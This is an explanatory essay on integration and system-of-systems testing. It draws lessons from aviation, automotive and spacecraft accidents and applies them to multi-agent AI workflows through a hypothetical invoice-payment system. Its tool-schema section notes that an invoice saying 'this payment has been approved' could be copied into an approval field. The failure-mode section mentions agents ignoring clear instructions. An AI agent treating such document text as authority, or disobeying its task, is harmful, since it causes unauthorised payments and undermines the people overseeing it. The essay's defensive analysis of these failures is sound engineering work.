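# Integration and system-of-systems testing in aerospace, automotive and defence, and what it offers AI agent systems

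## Why parts that pass their own tests can fail together

Integration testing checks how separately built parts work together. It matters most where many teams or companies contribute to one product, as they do for spacecraft, aircraft, cars and weapons. Each team tests its own part before delivery, but the assembled product can still fail. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because two teams' software used different units. Engineers in these industries have responded to such failures with written agreements about what passes between parts, tests in a set order, deliberately introduced faults, test rigs and outside reviewers. Software companies now have a related problem because they have begun to connect AI agents (programs in which a language model takes actions rather than only answering questions) so that one can pass work to the next.

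### Interfaces and the levels of testing

An interface is the point where one part hands data, commands or resources to another. NASA's systems engineering handbook lists mechanical, fluid, thermal, electrical, data, logical and human interfaces, so a battery that warms the instrument next to it has an interface with that instrument even if nobody drew one on the plans. The interface specification is the document that defines the format, units, range, timing and meaning of what crosses an interface. A program can check format, but meaning is harder to check because two teams can each use a word correctly by their own documents and still mean different things by it.

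Testers usually work up from small parts to larger ones. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the entry-level study text of a body that certifies software testers, sets out this order. A car that brakes by itself for obstacles, for example, has a radar, a controller that decides when to brake, and the brakes.

Component testing examines each part in isolation. For example, the radar's maker sets it on a bench and compares its readings with known distances. Integration testing examines the interfaces and interactions between parts, such as whether the controller interprets a distance the way the radar encodes it. System testing examines the behaviour of the whole, for instance by driving the car at a dummy on a test track. ISTQB adds a further level here, system integration testing, for the links between the finished system and outside systems or services. Acceptance testing comes last,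 and the decision to put the system into service rests on it. Ideally, the people who will use the system carry it out. Developers commonly run the component tests and the tests between components, a separate team tests the system, and the customer's side runs the acceptance tests. Separate testers are useful because people who did not write a part tend to notice faults that its author overlooks.

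NASA wants errors found at the lowest level of assembly and as early as possible, because a change then disturbs the project least. Engineers who find a radar fault on the bench only have to repair one radar, but if the fault first appears on the track, they have to search through three suppliers' products to find it. NASA's engineers therefore confirm that each incoming part has passed its own checks, build from the bottom up, and check every sub-assembly before fitting it into the next.

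Level-by-level testing relies on the inference that a part that behaved well at one level will behave well at the next. The inference is often good, but it leaves out emergent behaviour, which the whole shows but no part shows when tested alone. Emergent behaviour is frequently the reason for building a system, since neither a radar nor a brake can stop a car for a pedestrian on its own. It can also be a hazard, which is a condition that can lead to harm. Suppose the car brakes hard on a motorway because a steel sign hangs over the road. The radar correctly reported metal ahead, and the controller correctly braked for an object ahead. A search for broken parts would find none, which is why NASA has engineers check the assembled product separately for adverse emergent behaviour.

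No test campaign covers every condition, so engineers who have to convince a regulator or a customer write an assurance case, which consists of a claim about the system, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, draws a similar distinction between testing, which runs a system under selected conditions and compares the result with an expected one, and assurance, which combines testing with analysis and other evidence. Integration makes the argument harder because successful component tests, however many there are, are evidence about the components. A claim about the whole system needs a further reason why that evidence applies to the whole system.

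### Wholes that nobody fully controls

A car maker can order its suppliers to change a part. Some wholes have no such owner. Engineers call them systems of systems, and the standard definition comes from Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, who set two conditions. The parts must be operationally independent: if someone takes the whole apart, each part can still do useful work for its own users. They must also be managerially independent, which means that their owners acquire them separately and actually keep running them for purposes of their own. (SEBoK's *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (2025), the entry on the paper in a reference work for systems engineers, credits it with five characteristics. Maier's own text makes these two decisive.)

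The independence of its parts makes something a system of systems, not its size, complexity or distance. A complicated missile is still an ordinary system because its motor and sensor do not work independently. An air-defence network of radars, missile batteries and command centres is a system of systems if no single authority buys or commands it. If one body ran the network and removed everything that let its elements work alone, it would become an ordinary system, even with the same radars in the same places.

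Maier draws the line there because the designers of a system of systems control neither the development of the parts nor their use, only the interfaces. He repeats an older maxim of system architects: "The greatest dangers are also at the interfaces." Projects get into trouble when their developers overestimate their control, because they then provide no mechanism for getting independent owners to deliver what the whole system needs. The Internet is his example of a design that accepted its limits. Its standards bodies set the protocols and leave equipment and applications to others. Outsiders could therefore offer telephone calls over the Internet without asking the protocols' designers, but they could not guarantee call quality even when every layer worked as designed, because the underlying protocols made no guarantees about delay or error rate.

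Managerial independence can also make integration test results out of date. The owner of a part may change it for another customer, and the earlier results then apply to a combination that no longer exists.

### Agents, tools and handoffs

An agent is a language model in a loop that plans, calls tools, observes the results and continues. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the loop to distinguish an agent from a program that sends a model one question and prints the reply. The model plans, and the software around it turns its output into actions and feeds the outcomes back. A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as a database search or a bank transfer. A handoff is a message that passes work or results from one agent to another. An orchestrator is an agent or program that divides a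 job, gives the pieces to other agents and collects what they return. An agent system is several agents doing one job, together with their tools and the software that connects them.

Two open protocols cover most of the connections AI agents make. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how agents reach tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) standardises how agents find one another, delegate tasks and exchange results. McCaffrey's *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026) describes MCP as the standard method for its purpose. Before A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), engineers wrote custom code for every pairing of agents from different frameworks. The foundation hosts A2A and so has an interest in this account, but the problem is familiar in any trade without common connectors. The protocols specify how a message travels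 but not what the receiver will do with it. The foundation acknowledges that A2A does not describe what a supplier's agent does inside its own process.

A benchmark score for a language model is roughly equivalent to a component test. Guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute, *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), warns that a model with strong leaderboard results may still fail once developers connect it to their own data, filters and retrieval software and use it in longer conversations. The institute instead uses component tests to find out which part is at fault after the whole system has underperformed.

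These worries apply to fewer existing agent systems than the talk suggests. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found in mid-2026 that organisations rarely connect agents by design. The main exception is coding assistants, in which an orchestrator sends subtasks to workers in parallel. Some customer-service systems also have a router agent that hands each query to a specialist, but it usually passes on the full original context, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. The study covered a selection of firms in a fast-moving market, so its findings are only a snapshot. Because connected agents are rare, there is also little evidence about failures between agents from different companies, and constructed examples have to supplement it.

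### The invoice system

Suppose a company buys three agents from three suppliers. The reader agent opens every document that arrives and writes a record with a number, the sender's name, the amount and the bank account. It hands the record to the approver agent, which compares the amount with the department's remaining budget and approves or refuses the record. The approver hands approved records to the payment agent, which pays them through the company's bank.

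The invoice system's design looks careful because it follows the old office rule that nobody should be able both to start and to approve a consequential action. Reid and colleagues cite this rule and suggest that organisations extend it to agents.

Whether it is a system of systems depends on the contracts. Each agent could do useful work for another customer, so the parts are operationally independent. If the company installs fixed versions and decides when to replace them, Maier's managerial condition is not met, and the company has an ordinary system with complicated parts. If the suppliers run the agents as services and update them when they like, both conditions are met. Specialist suppliers already sell agents this way, which makes the system harder to test.

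Now a paper merchant sends an invoice for €8,000. The payment is slow, so the merchant sends a reminder for the same €8,000. The department has €20,000 left.

The reader agent has instructions to make one record for every document that requests payment. It correctly makes record 114 from the invoice and record 152 from the reminder. The approver agent has instructions to approve any record that fits the remaining budget. It approves the first €8,000 from a budget of €20,000 and the second from the €12,000 that is left. The payment agent has instructions to pay each approved record once and never to pay the same record number twice. Because the two records have different numbers, it pays both, and the company spends €16,000 on a debt of €8,000.

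Every agent followed its instructions and would pass its component tests, whether for accurate transcription, correct arithmetic or no repeated record numbers. Integration tests that sent a single invoice across each interface would also pass. The problem is that the reader agent treats a record as representing a document, while the payment agent's safeguard against double payment only works if a record represents a debt. No interface specification defined which meaning applied, and each supplier could reasonably assume that another was responsible for duplicates.

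The payment agent was never told that the second document was a reminder, because the reader agent's record has no field for that. Reid and colleagues found that this kind of context was passed on intact in the simpler deployments. A more capable payment agent might have noticed two equal sums going to one account and stopped to ask, but it might also have stopped legitimate payments, such as two months' rent. When the company complains, each supplier can produce a log proving that its agent did as it was told. The double payment is a small example of the larger claim that safe agents need not make a safe group. Reid and colleagues make the general point that some failures in such systems have no single faulty agent to find.

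### How the number of interfaces grows

With three agents, somebody could have caught this by reading the three sets of instructions together. That soon becomes impractical as agents are added, because *n* parts have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairwise interfaces. Three parts have 3, ten have 45, and thirty have 435.

The formula gives the maximum number of interfaces. The invoice system uses two of its three possible interfaces, and would use the third if somebody let the payment agent ask the reader agent for a missing account number. An orchestrator can also reduce the number. If it is one of thirty parts and every handoff passes through it, there are 29 connections instead of a possible 435. But if the orchestrator forwards the reader agent's record unchanged, the misunderstanding remains. A shared protocol also leaves it in place, because it saves engineers from writing separate connecting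 code for all 435 pairs but doesn't make the parts agree on what a record is.

In other ways the formula counts too little. Tools are parts too, so if each of the three agents has two tools of its own, the invoice system has nine parts and 36 possible pairs. The formula also counts only pairs, whereas the double payment needed all three agents and two documents in succession. Thirty parts contain 4,060 possible groups of three.

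Nobody tests all of that, for spacecraft or for software. Engineers choose what to test and rely on properties of the parts to justify skipping the rest. So anyone borrowing one of their practices for agents first needs to know what it requires of the thing being tested, and whether agent systems meet that requirement.

Component testing assumes that a part's behaviour when tested alone reliably predicts its behaviour in the full system. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists this among eight assumptions of established test practice that are harder to satisfy with AI agents. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), which maps 262 papers on validating agentic systems, also argues that failures often arise from how the planner, memory, tools, users and other agents interact. It notes that its comparison uses a simplified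 picture of classical testing, and that unit and integration tests remain necessary.

The double payment would also have happened with three conventional programs instead of agents. All three parts behaved the same after assembly as they had when tested separately, so they met the requirement of stable behaviour, but the system lacked an agreed meaning for one word.

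## Writing down what each part assumes about the others

The invoice system paid twice because the payment agent's safeguard depended on a property of records that no other agent guaranteed. Investigators have found the same pattern in aircraft and car accidents, often timing the events to the second. In each of the four cases below, people on one side of an interface relied on a false assumption about the other side, which somebody could have written down and tested.

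### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance device that works without ground equipment. When two aircraft get too close, their TCAS devices coordinate so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

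According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators, the controller noticed the conflict late and began ordering the Tupolev to descend at 21:34:49. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. A Tupolev pilot pointed out the contradiction, and the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS, so both aircraft were descending, at almost the same rate. They collided at 21:35:32, and all 71 people aboard died.

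Both TCAS devices had given the right advice at the same moment. The advice separates two aircraft only if neither crew does the opposite, and the designers of TCAS assumed that no crew would. The documents that crews and controllers worked from did not support that assumption. One annex to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) rules warned pilots against manoeuvring opposite to TCAS advice, while another ICAO document called the advice assistance and left the choice of action to the pilot. The manufacturer's guide required pilots to follow the advice but also called TCAS a backup to air traffic control. The Tupolev's flight manual ranked the controller's instructions and looking out of the window as the most important protection.

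The controller's rules also depended on him hearing pilots' reports, because they required him to stop instructing an aircraft once its pilot reported a TCAS manoeuvre. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after the TCAS advice, but he did not hear them, and no automatic link carried the advice to the ground. Controllers in Karlsruhe received a conflict alarm more than two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. Technicians in Zurich had disconnected the direct lines for maintenance without telling neighbouring centres, and Karlsruhe's rules barred its controllers from contacting the aircraft before coordinating with Zurich.

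Reading the manuals side by side would have revealed the contradiction. Simulating two crews and a controller together, and having the controller order one aircraft to descend just before TCAS told it to climb, would have shown how crews respond. Tests in which pilots always obeyed TCAS could not show how crews handle conflicting instructions.

The investigation report of May 2004 concludes that the only acceptable procedure is for the crew to follow the advice at once and tell the controller. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, took the same position, with exceptions for dangers such as hitting the ground. *Überlingen*, on the aviation blog MiGFlug, dates ICAO's change of the rule to November 2003. It says Japanese investigators had asked for the same change eleven days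 after the collision because of a near miss between two Japan Airlines aircraft in 2001, so there was evidence against the assumption before the accident.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Crews were also the part left unexamined in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, which together killed 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor reading indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. On both flights that sensor was wrong, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

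Boeing's safety analysis had considered an unwanted MCAS command and rated the hazard "major", which calls for less rigorous analysis than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Boeing chose this rating because it assumed the pilots would recognise the movement, trim against it and, if necessary, switch off the electric trim. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this reasoning in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had tested the pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabiliser the way MCAS would. It had not simulated a failed angle sensor, so the test pilots had little to deal with beyond the nose dropping and the controls growing heavy.

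A failed sensor triggered MCAS and also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out which of several alarms mattered while the aircraft kept pitching down. The NTSB found that they did not respond as Boeing had assumed in its hazard ratings.

The assumption had some basis. A day before the Lion Air crash, another crew met the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the electric trim and landed, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. The Ethiopian crew also switched off the trim, but could not move the stabiliser by hand at their speed and later switched it back on. Boeing also had some evidence against the assumption. In 2020 a US House committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and had judged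 the outcome catastrophic, whereas Boeing's analysis allowed four seconds.

Pilots could not correct the assumption either, because Boeing's crew manual did not describe MCAS, even though the system's safety depended on them. Boeing needed to change its test only slightly, by failing the sensor instead of moving the stabiliser and by using ordinary airline pilots who did not expect the failure.

### Tempe, 2018

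On 18 March 2018 a Volvo under the control of Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not provided for people crossing outside crosswalks. The system alternated between classifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and at every change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path.

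The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to then hold back the brakes for one second, because the engineers worried that it would brake violently for false alarms. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently.

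Uber's design relied on the operator in the driver's seat to brake during that second, but didn't alert her when it began. She had looked down towards her phone for five of the last six seconds, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut its crews from two operators to one (Fortune, 2019). The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safeguards against it as a contributing cause.

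The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it took control. Volvo and Uber gave two reasons. The radars of both systems used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. Switching off the Volvo's emergency braking solved both interface problems, but it also removed a protection that Uber had only partly replaced.

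Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. With its braking system, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own system and assumed ideal sensors, so the result is closer to a best case than a forecast. Fortune also reported Uber's claim, likewise about its own system, that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

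Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, but ordinary traffic seldom tests what happens when the software holds back while the operator is looking away. Staged crossings on a closed track, with operators partway through long, uneventful drives, would have tested this directly. Running the same crossings with the Volvo's automatic braking on and off would have shown the effect of disabling it.

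### Washington, 2025

The collision near Washington National Airport on 29 January 2025 supports much the same reading. An Army Black Hawk helicopter hit a regional jet, and 67 people died. A published helicopter route ran along the Potomac River beneath the approach to one of the airport's runways. In urgent recommendations that March, the NTSB calculated that a helicopter at the route's 200-foot ceiling could pass about 75 feet below a landing aircraft. It also counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner came within a nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically.

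The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which publishes the routes and runs the control tower, assumed that pilots would see one another and keep apart. The helicopter's crew told the controller that they had the jet in sight, at night and against city lights, but apparently they did not. TCAS could not make up for this because it does not issue climb or descend advice close to the ground, so the jet's crew heard only a traffic warning, some 20 seconds before impact. The board's finding of probable cause, in January 2026, centred on the placement of the route and the reliance on visual separation.

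Unlike in the other accidents, a part had departed from its specification, because the helicopter was above its ceiling, at around 278 feet. Yet NTSB tests on similar helicopters found altimeters reading 80 to 130 feet too low in flight. That error is larger than the 75-foot margin, so a crew could hold 200 feet on the dial and still be at the height of a landing jet. Drawing the route, the approach path and the altimeter error on one chart would have shown this without a flight test.

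| Accident | Assumption | Who held it | Why it was false | Test that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Überlingen, 2002 | No crew will manoeuvre against TCAS advice | Designers of TCAS and authors of the rules | Rules and manuals disagreed on whether TCAS or the controller took priority | Two crews and a controller in one simulation, with a contrary order just before the advice |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Pilots will quickly recognise and stop a wrong MCAS command | Boeing, with the FAA's acceptance | The sensor fault behind the command also set off several other alarms | A failed sensor in the simulator, with airline pilots who do not expect it |
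| Tempe, 2018 | The operator will brake when the software holds back | Uber | The operator was looking away, and the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact | Staged crossings late in long drives, with the Volvo's braking on and off |
| Washington, 2025 | Pilots will see and avoid each other where the routes cross | FAA | The crew did not see the jet, and the vertical margin was smaller than the altimeter error | Both paths and the altimeter error on one chart, checked against recorded near misses |

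### Finding the unsafe commands

These assumptions are easy to spot in hindsight, but engineers need a way to search for them in advance. Aviation and car companies use one such method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out the procedure. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who sends commands to whom and what information comes back. At Überlingen, the diagram would have had two arrows, from TCAS and from the controller, pointing at one crew, and in the Volvo, two arrows pointing at one brake module. In each case, the analysts would next ask which command takes priority.

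Next the analysts ask in what circumstances each command would be unsafe. STPA gives four possibilities. A controller may fail to give a command that safety requires, or give one that creates a hazard. It may give an otherwise safe command too early, too late or in the wrong order. It may also stop a continuous command too soon or continue it too long.

In the invoice system, the command to examine is the payment agent's transfer. The company wants to avoid paying money it doesn't owe or leaving its suppliers unpaid.

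- **No transfer when one is needed.** The agent withholds the second of two equal rent payments because it resembles a duplicate, and the landlord charges a late fee.
- **A transfer that creates a hazard.** The agent pays record 152, the reminder, after it has paid record 114 for the same debt.
- **Wrong time or order.** The agent pays after the approver has withdrawn its approval, or before the merchant's corrected bank details arrive.
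- **Wrong duration.** A single transfer has no duration, but a monthly standing payment does, and it may continue after the contract has ended.

Each entry becomes a constraint. The second becomes "the payment agent must not pay a record if the company has already paid the debt it represents". The analysts then ask how the agent could break this constraint when nothing is faulty. They find the cause on the diagram, where no message to the payment agent identifies the debt. The remedy is to add a field to the reader agent's record, such as the merchant's own invoice number, which the reminder would normally repeat.

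Because of the first entry, the system can't simply block payments of the same amount. A list of bad payments alone would not have included that entry. But STPA only prompts people to think of circumstances. If nobody on the team has dealt with a payment reminder, the four questions won't lead them to think of one.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt the method to agents. They list the people the agent affects and what each of them values, then turn each value into a loss. In their example, a user books a clinic appointment over a work meeting, and a calendar agent moves the meeting and mentions the reason in its email to colleagues. The user values privacy and the colleagues value prompt notice, so the analysis produces two requirements: emails must leave out private details unless the user agrees, and the agent must notify participants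 of every change.

### Checking who guarantees each assumption

STPA produces constraints, but engineers still have to decide which part is responsible for each. They can do this with assume-guarantee contracts. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) gives the general theory. A contract for a part is a pair (*A*, *G*), where *A* is what the part needs from its surroundings and *G* is what it delivers. The part satisfies the contract if *G* holds whenever *A* does, so it doesn't have to deliver *G* when *A* fails.

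To connect the parts, engineers check an implication for each one. The guarantees of the other parts, together with known facts about the outside world, must imply its assumption. For the payment agent this is

*G*(reader) and *G*(approver) and *E* ⇒ *A*(payment),

where *E* stands for the facts about the world. *G*(reader) and *G*(approver) are the instructions those agents already have, one record per document and no approval beyond the remaining budget. *A*(payment) is that each record number represents a separate debt. The implication holds if *E* includes the statement that merchants send exactly one document per debt. Merchants send reminders, so the statement is false.

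Writing out the implication reveals the missing premise, that each debt has only one document, and suggests a test with two documents for one debt. The premise happened to be true in the earlier tests, which used single invoices. The payment agent's other needs can be checked the same way.

| What the payment agent needs | Who could guarantee it | Present position |
|---|---|---|
| Each record number represents a separate debt | Reader agent | Not guaranteed; it makes one record per document |
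| The amount is in euros | Reader agent | True only while every merchant invoices in euros |
| The account belongs to the merchant | The company's list of suppliers | Not guaranteed; the reader agent copies whatever account the document shows |
| The approval still stands at the moment of payment | Approver agent | Not guaranteed; approvals have no expiry date and no way to withdraw them |

Contracts need extra care when parts depend on each other. The approver agent relies on the payment agent to report what it has spent, and the payment agent relies on the approver agent to approve only what the budget allows. If each contract only requires one part to do its job provided the other does, both contracts can hold while neither part does anything useful. Engineers avoid this circularity by ordering the dependencies in time, so that each approval may depend on the reports of earlier payments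 but not on the payment it authorises.

A contract helps only if it records the assumptions that matter and the software follows it. NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter had a written specification for the units in its navigation software, but one team's program did not follow it. The guidance code reused on the first Ariane 5 rocket depended on the flight path of Ariane 4, which Ariane 5 did not share.

### What a tool schema leaves open

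Agent systems already contain a simple kind of contract. Tools that agents reach through MCP come with a schema, a description of their inputs that a program can check. The schema for the payment tool might require a record number as text, an amount as a number and an account as text. If the payment agent sends "eight thousand" as the amount, software rejects the call before any money moves. Such checks take little computing and catch many mistakes.

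The schema does not settle what a value means. It accepts both 8000 and 800000, and the type "number" does not determine whether the tool counts in euros or cents. A field description can specify the unit, but the model has to interpret that text, and no program enforces it. Records 114 and 152 both fit the schema.

The schema also doesn't verify authority. It can require a field saying "approved", but it can't establish that the approver agent filled it in or was entitled to approve that sum for that department. If an invoice contains the words "this payment has been approved" and the reader agent copies them into the field, the record still satisfies the schema.

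Data can also go out of date between agents. A bank account may be correct when the reader agent writes the record but wrong by the time the payment agent uses it. Another team may have spent some of the €12,000 in the approver's budget in the meantime. A type check gives the same result on old data as on new, so it can't detect this.

MCP lets a tool's author add annotations, but Doshi and colleagues point out that these are few and optional, and that the protocol advises treating tools as untrusted. They propose mandatory labels for what a tool can do, whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is verified. Software outside the agent would intercept each call and apply rules that block some flows, require others, allow safe ones, and ask a person about the rest. In the invoice system, it could block any payment whose approval did not come from the approver agent, require a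 budget update after every payment, and ask a person when two records share a merchant and an amount. Someone would then have to spend a few seconds checking the rent payment, but the reminder would not lead to an €8,000 payment.

They tested the idea by building a formal model of the calendar agent in Alloy, a language whose analyser searches all possible sequences of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found a sequence in which a private detail reached an outside email. With the rules, it found no violation, and ordinary rescheduling still worked. The result applies only to a model of limited size. They had not yet built the software that would intercept real calls, and it would be only as reliable as the labels. If a supplier mislabels a tool, a call can satisfy the rules and still leak private data.

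### Checking the workflow before it runs

Schemas cover one connection at a time, while other checks examine the whole arrangement of agents before it runs. *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks* (Flandre, Nwala and Giabbanelli, 2026) compared ten platforms for building agent workflows and found that none checked all three of data types, expected behaviour and coordination between agents before deployment. Four checked none of them. Most platforms relied on filters that act while the system runs, but a filter that inspects content cannot detect, for example, that a workflow lets an agent bypass the human who is supposed to approve its actions.

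Their alternative describes a workflow as a graph of typed blocks, such as "observe", "assess", "plan" and "enforce", and applies twelve rules to it. One rule requires several sources of evidence to merge into a single finding before anything changes, so the system does not count the same event twice. Another requires strong actions to pass through one decision point. Others check that the receiving block accepts the type of message it gets, that decisions that depend on past events have access to them, and that people can still appeal a ban.

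Their program found every planted fault in a set of 48 workflows, half of them sound and half with one to three errors. It also gave the expected result on 168 variants that kept the logic but split or merged agents. As they acknowledge, this result is limited because they created the faults by breaking the same twelve rules the program checks. It shows that the program applies those rules correctly, but not how many faults in real workflows the rules would cover. All the test cases also came from three examples about moderating social media and Wikipedia.

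The invoice system would pass the rule on message types, since the payment agent accepts approved records. It would probably also pass the rule on merging evidence, because the invoice and the reminder enter through the same reader agent and the graph shows one stream. The rule on past events would catch the fault only if the designer had marked the payment agent as needing a record of which debts the company has already paid, and a designer who had thought of that would have little need for the rule. These checks are good at finding connections the designer left out, but they cannot supply an assumption that nobody has stated.

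The list of connections may also change once the system is running. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* notes that agents may choose their sources and tools at run time, and that other agents can join after certification. A check on the original design does not cover a tool the agent adopted later, so a company that relies on such checks has to limit its agents to checked tools or repeat the analysis when the set changes.

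### How agent systems have failed in recorded runs

The most widely cited evidence on what goes wrong between agents is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). They recorded agent systems working mostly on programming and mathematics problems. Expert annotators read 150 of these records, called traces, and built failure categories from what they saw. They refined the definitions until independent annotators largely agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The researchers then compared a language model's labels with the human ones and used the model to categorise a much larger set of traces.

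The result was fourteen failure modes in three groups. The first version of the paper covered five agent frameworks and later ones seven. A 2025 revision attributed 41.8% of failures to specification, 36.9% to misalignment between agents and 21.3% to verification of the result. The order is the same in the figures that Flandre and colleagues cite from 1,642 traces, which are 44.2% for system design (the renamed specification group), 32.3% for misalignment between agents and 23.5% for verification.

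These percentages are shares of the failures that annotators labelled, not the chance that a system fails, and they come from open-source frameworks running models that are now well out of date. I would trust the order of the groups more than the percentages, but neither very much, because the boundaries between groups are debatable. For example, the double payment could count as poor design, since no specification defined a record, or equally as misalignment between agents, since the reader agent did not pass on that the second document was a reminder.

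The taxonomy's design group includes agents that disobey the task they were given. Some of these failures come from vague instructions, which a better specification can fix, but a model can also ignore a clear instruction.

### Contracts that hold with a stated probability

Under a conventional contract, a part either meets its guarantee or breaks it. A reader agent that transcribes 99 of every 100 amounts correctly breaks an absolute guarantee of accuracy, though it may be more accurate than the clerk it replaced. A probabilistic contract states that whenever the assumption *A* holds, the guarantee *G* holds with probability at least *p*.

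Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay proved in *Probabilistic Contracts* (2011) that if one part meets its contract with probability at least *p* and another with probability at least *q*, the two together meet both with probability at least *p* + *q* − 1. In the worst case, the failure rates add up. If three agents each meet their contracts 99% of the time, the company can count on all three doing so at least 97% of the time, so out of 1,000 invoices a month, up to 30 could go wrong on average. The rule holds even if the agents' errors are not independent, which is useful because agents built on the same underlying model may well make the same mistakes.

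Independence does matter when a company adds a second agent to catch the errors of the first. If each agent misses 5% of duplicates and their misses are unrelated, the pair misses 0.25%. If both run on the same model and overlook the same badly scanned reminders, the pair may miss close to 5%. The company can find out which case applies only by testing both agents on the same documents.

The probability also applies only to inputs like those it was measured on. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* warns that variation measured for a single output behaves differently along a chain, because each output becomes the next input. An approver agent that scored 99% on clean records has no known score on the records that a struggling reader agent produces. To rely on the 99% figure, the company has to show that the reader agent's real output resembles the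 test records, or measure the approver again on that output.

Most importantly, a reliability figure applies only where the assumption behind it holds. Suppose tests show that the payment agent pays each record number exactly once in 99.99% of cases. If an invoice and its reminder had different record numbers, the agent would still pay the merchant twice almost every time.

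## Testing each interface, then the whole chain

After writing down an assumption, engineers have to test each interface, and then the assembled chain, to find out whether the parts meet it. In three spacecraft failures, the teams had skipped that joint test, cut it short or run it with a substitute for a real part.

### Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to study the planet's weather and relay signals from a later lander. Lockheed Martin built the spacecraft and operated it from Denver. Navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which manages planetary missions for NASA from California, worked out its course. One of the interfaces between the two teams was a computer file about small thruster firings.

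The orbiter controlled its orientation with flywheels. Sunlight pressure gradually drove the wheels towards their limit, and the orbiter then fired thrusters while it slowed them down. Each firing also pushed it slightly off course. A program on the ground calculated the impulse of every firing (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to the file. The navigators' software read the file and adjusted the predicted course.

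The interface specification required thruster impulse in newton-seconds, but the ground program wrote it in pound-force seconds, according to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999). One pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software counted only one newton-second for every 4.45 the thrusters delivered. The orbiter's onboard software did the same calculation in the correct unit.

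The error in a single firing was tiny. At the orbiter's launch mass of 629 kilograms, an impulse of one pound-force second changes its speed by about 7 millimetres per second, and the navigation software would have counted 1.6. But over 100 days the missing 5.5 millimetres per second adds up to about 47 kilometres, ignoring gravity and later course corrections.

The firings also came 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. The same navigators were flying Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier spacecraft with symmetrical solar arrays. The orbiter had an array on one side only, so sunlight twisted it more. Engineers had planned to turn the orbiter 180 degrees every day to cancel the effect. They later decided the manoeuvre was unnecessary, and nobody told the navigators.

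In mid-September 1999 the navigators aimed for a first pass 226 kilometres above Mars. Over the next week their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and an hour before the orbiter fired its main engine it had fallen as low as 110. Engineers thought the orbiter could survive a pass as low as 80 kilometres. On 23 September it passed behind the planet 49 seconds earlier than predicted, and controllers never regained contact. Six days later the teams found the factor of 4.45. Using the correct figures, they calculated that the first pass had been at 57 kilometres.

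### Why nobody resolved the April anomaly

The navigators had seen signs of the error five months earlier. They could not use the file for the first four months of the flight because it had format errors and wrong data about the orbiter's orientation. Instead, the contractor emailed them when firings happened, and they estimated the effects themselves. Within a week of getting usable files in April 1999, they noticed that the figures understated the pushes.

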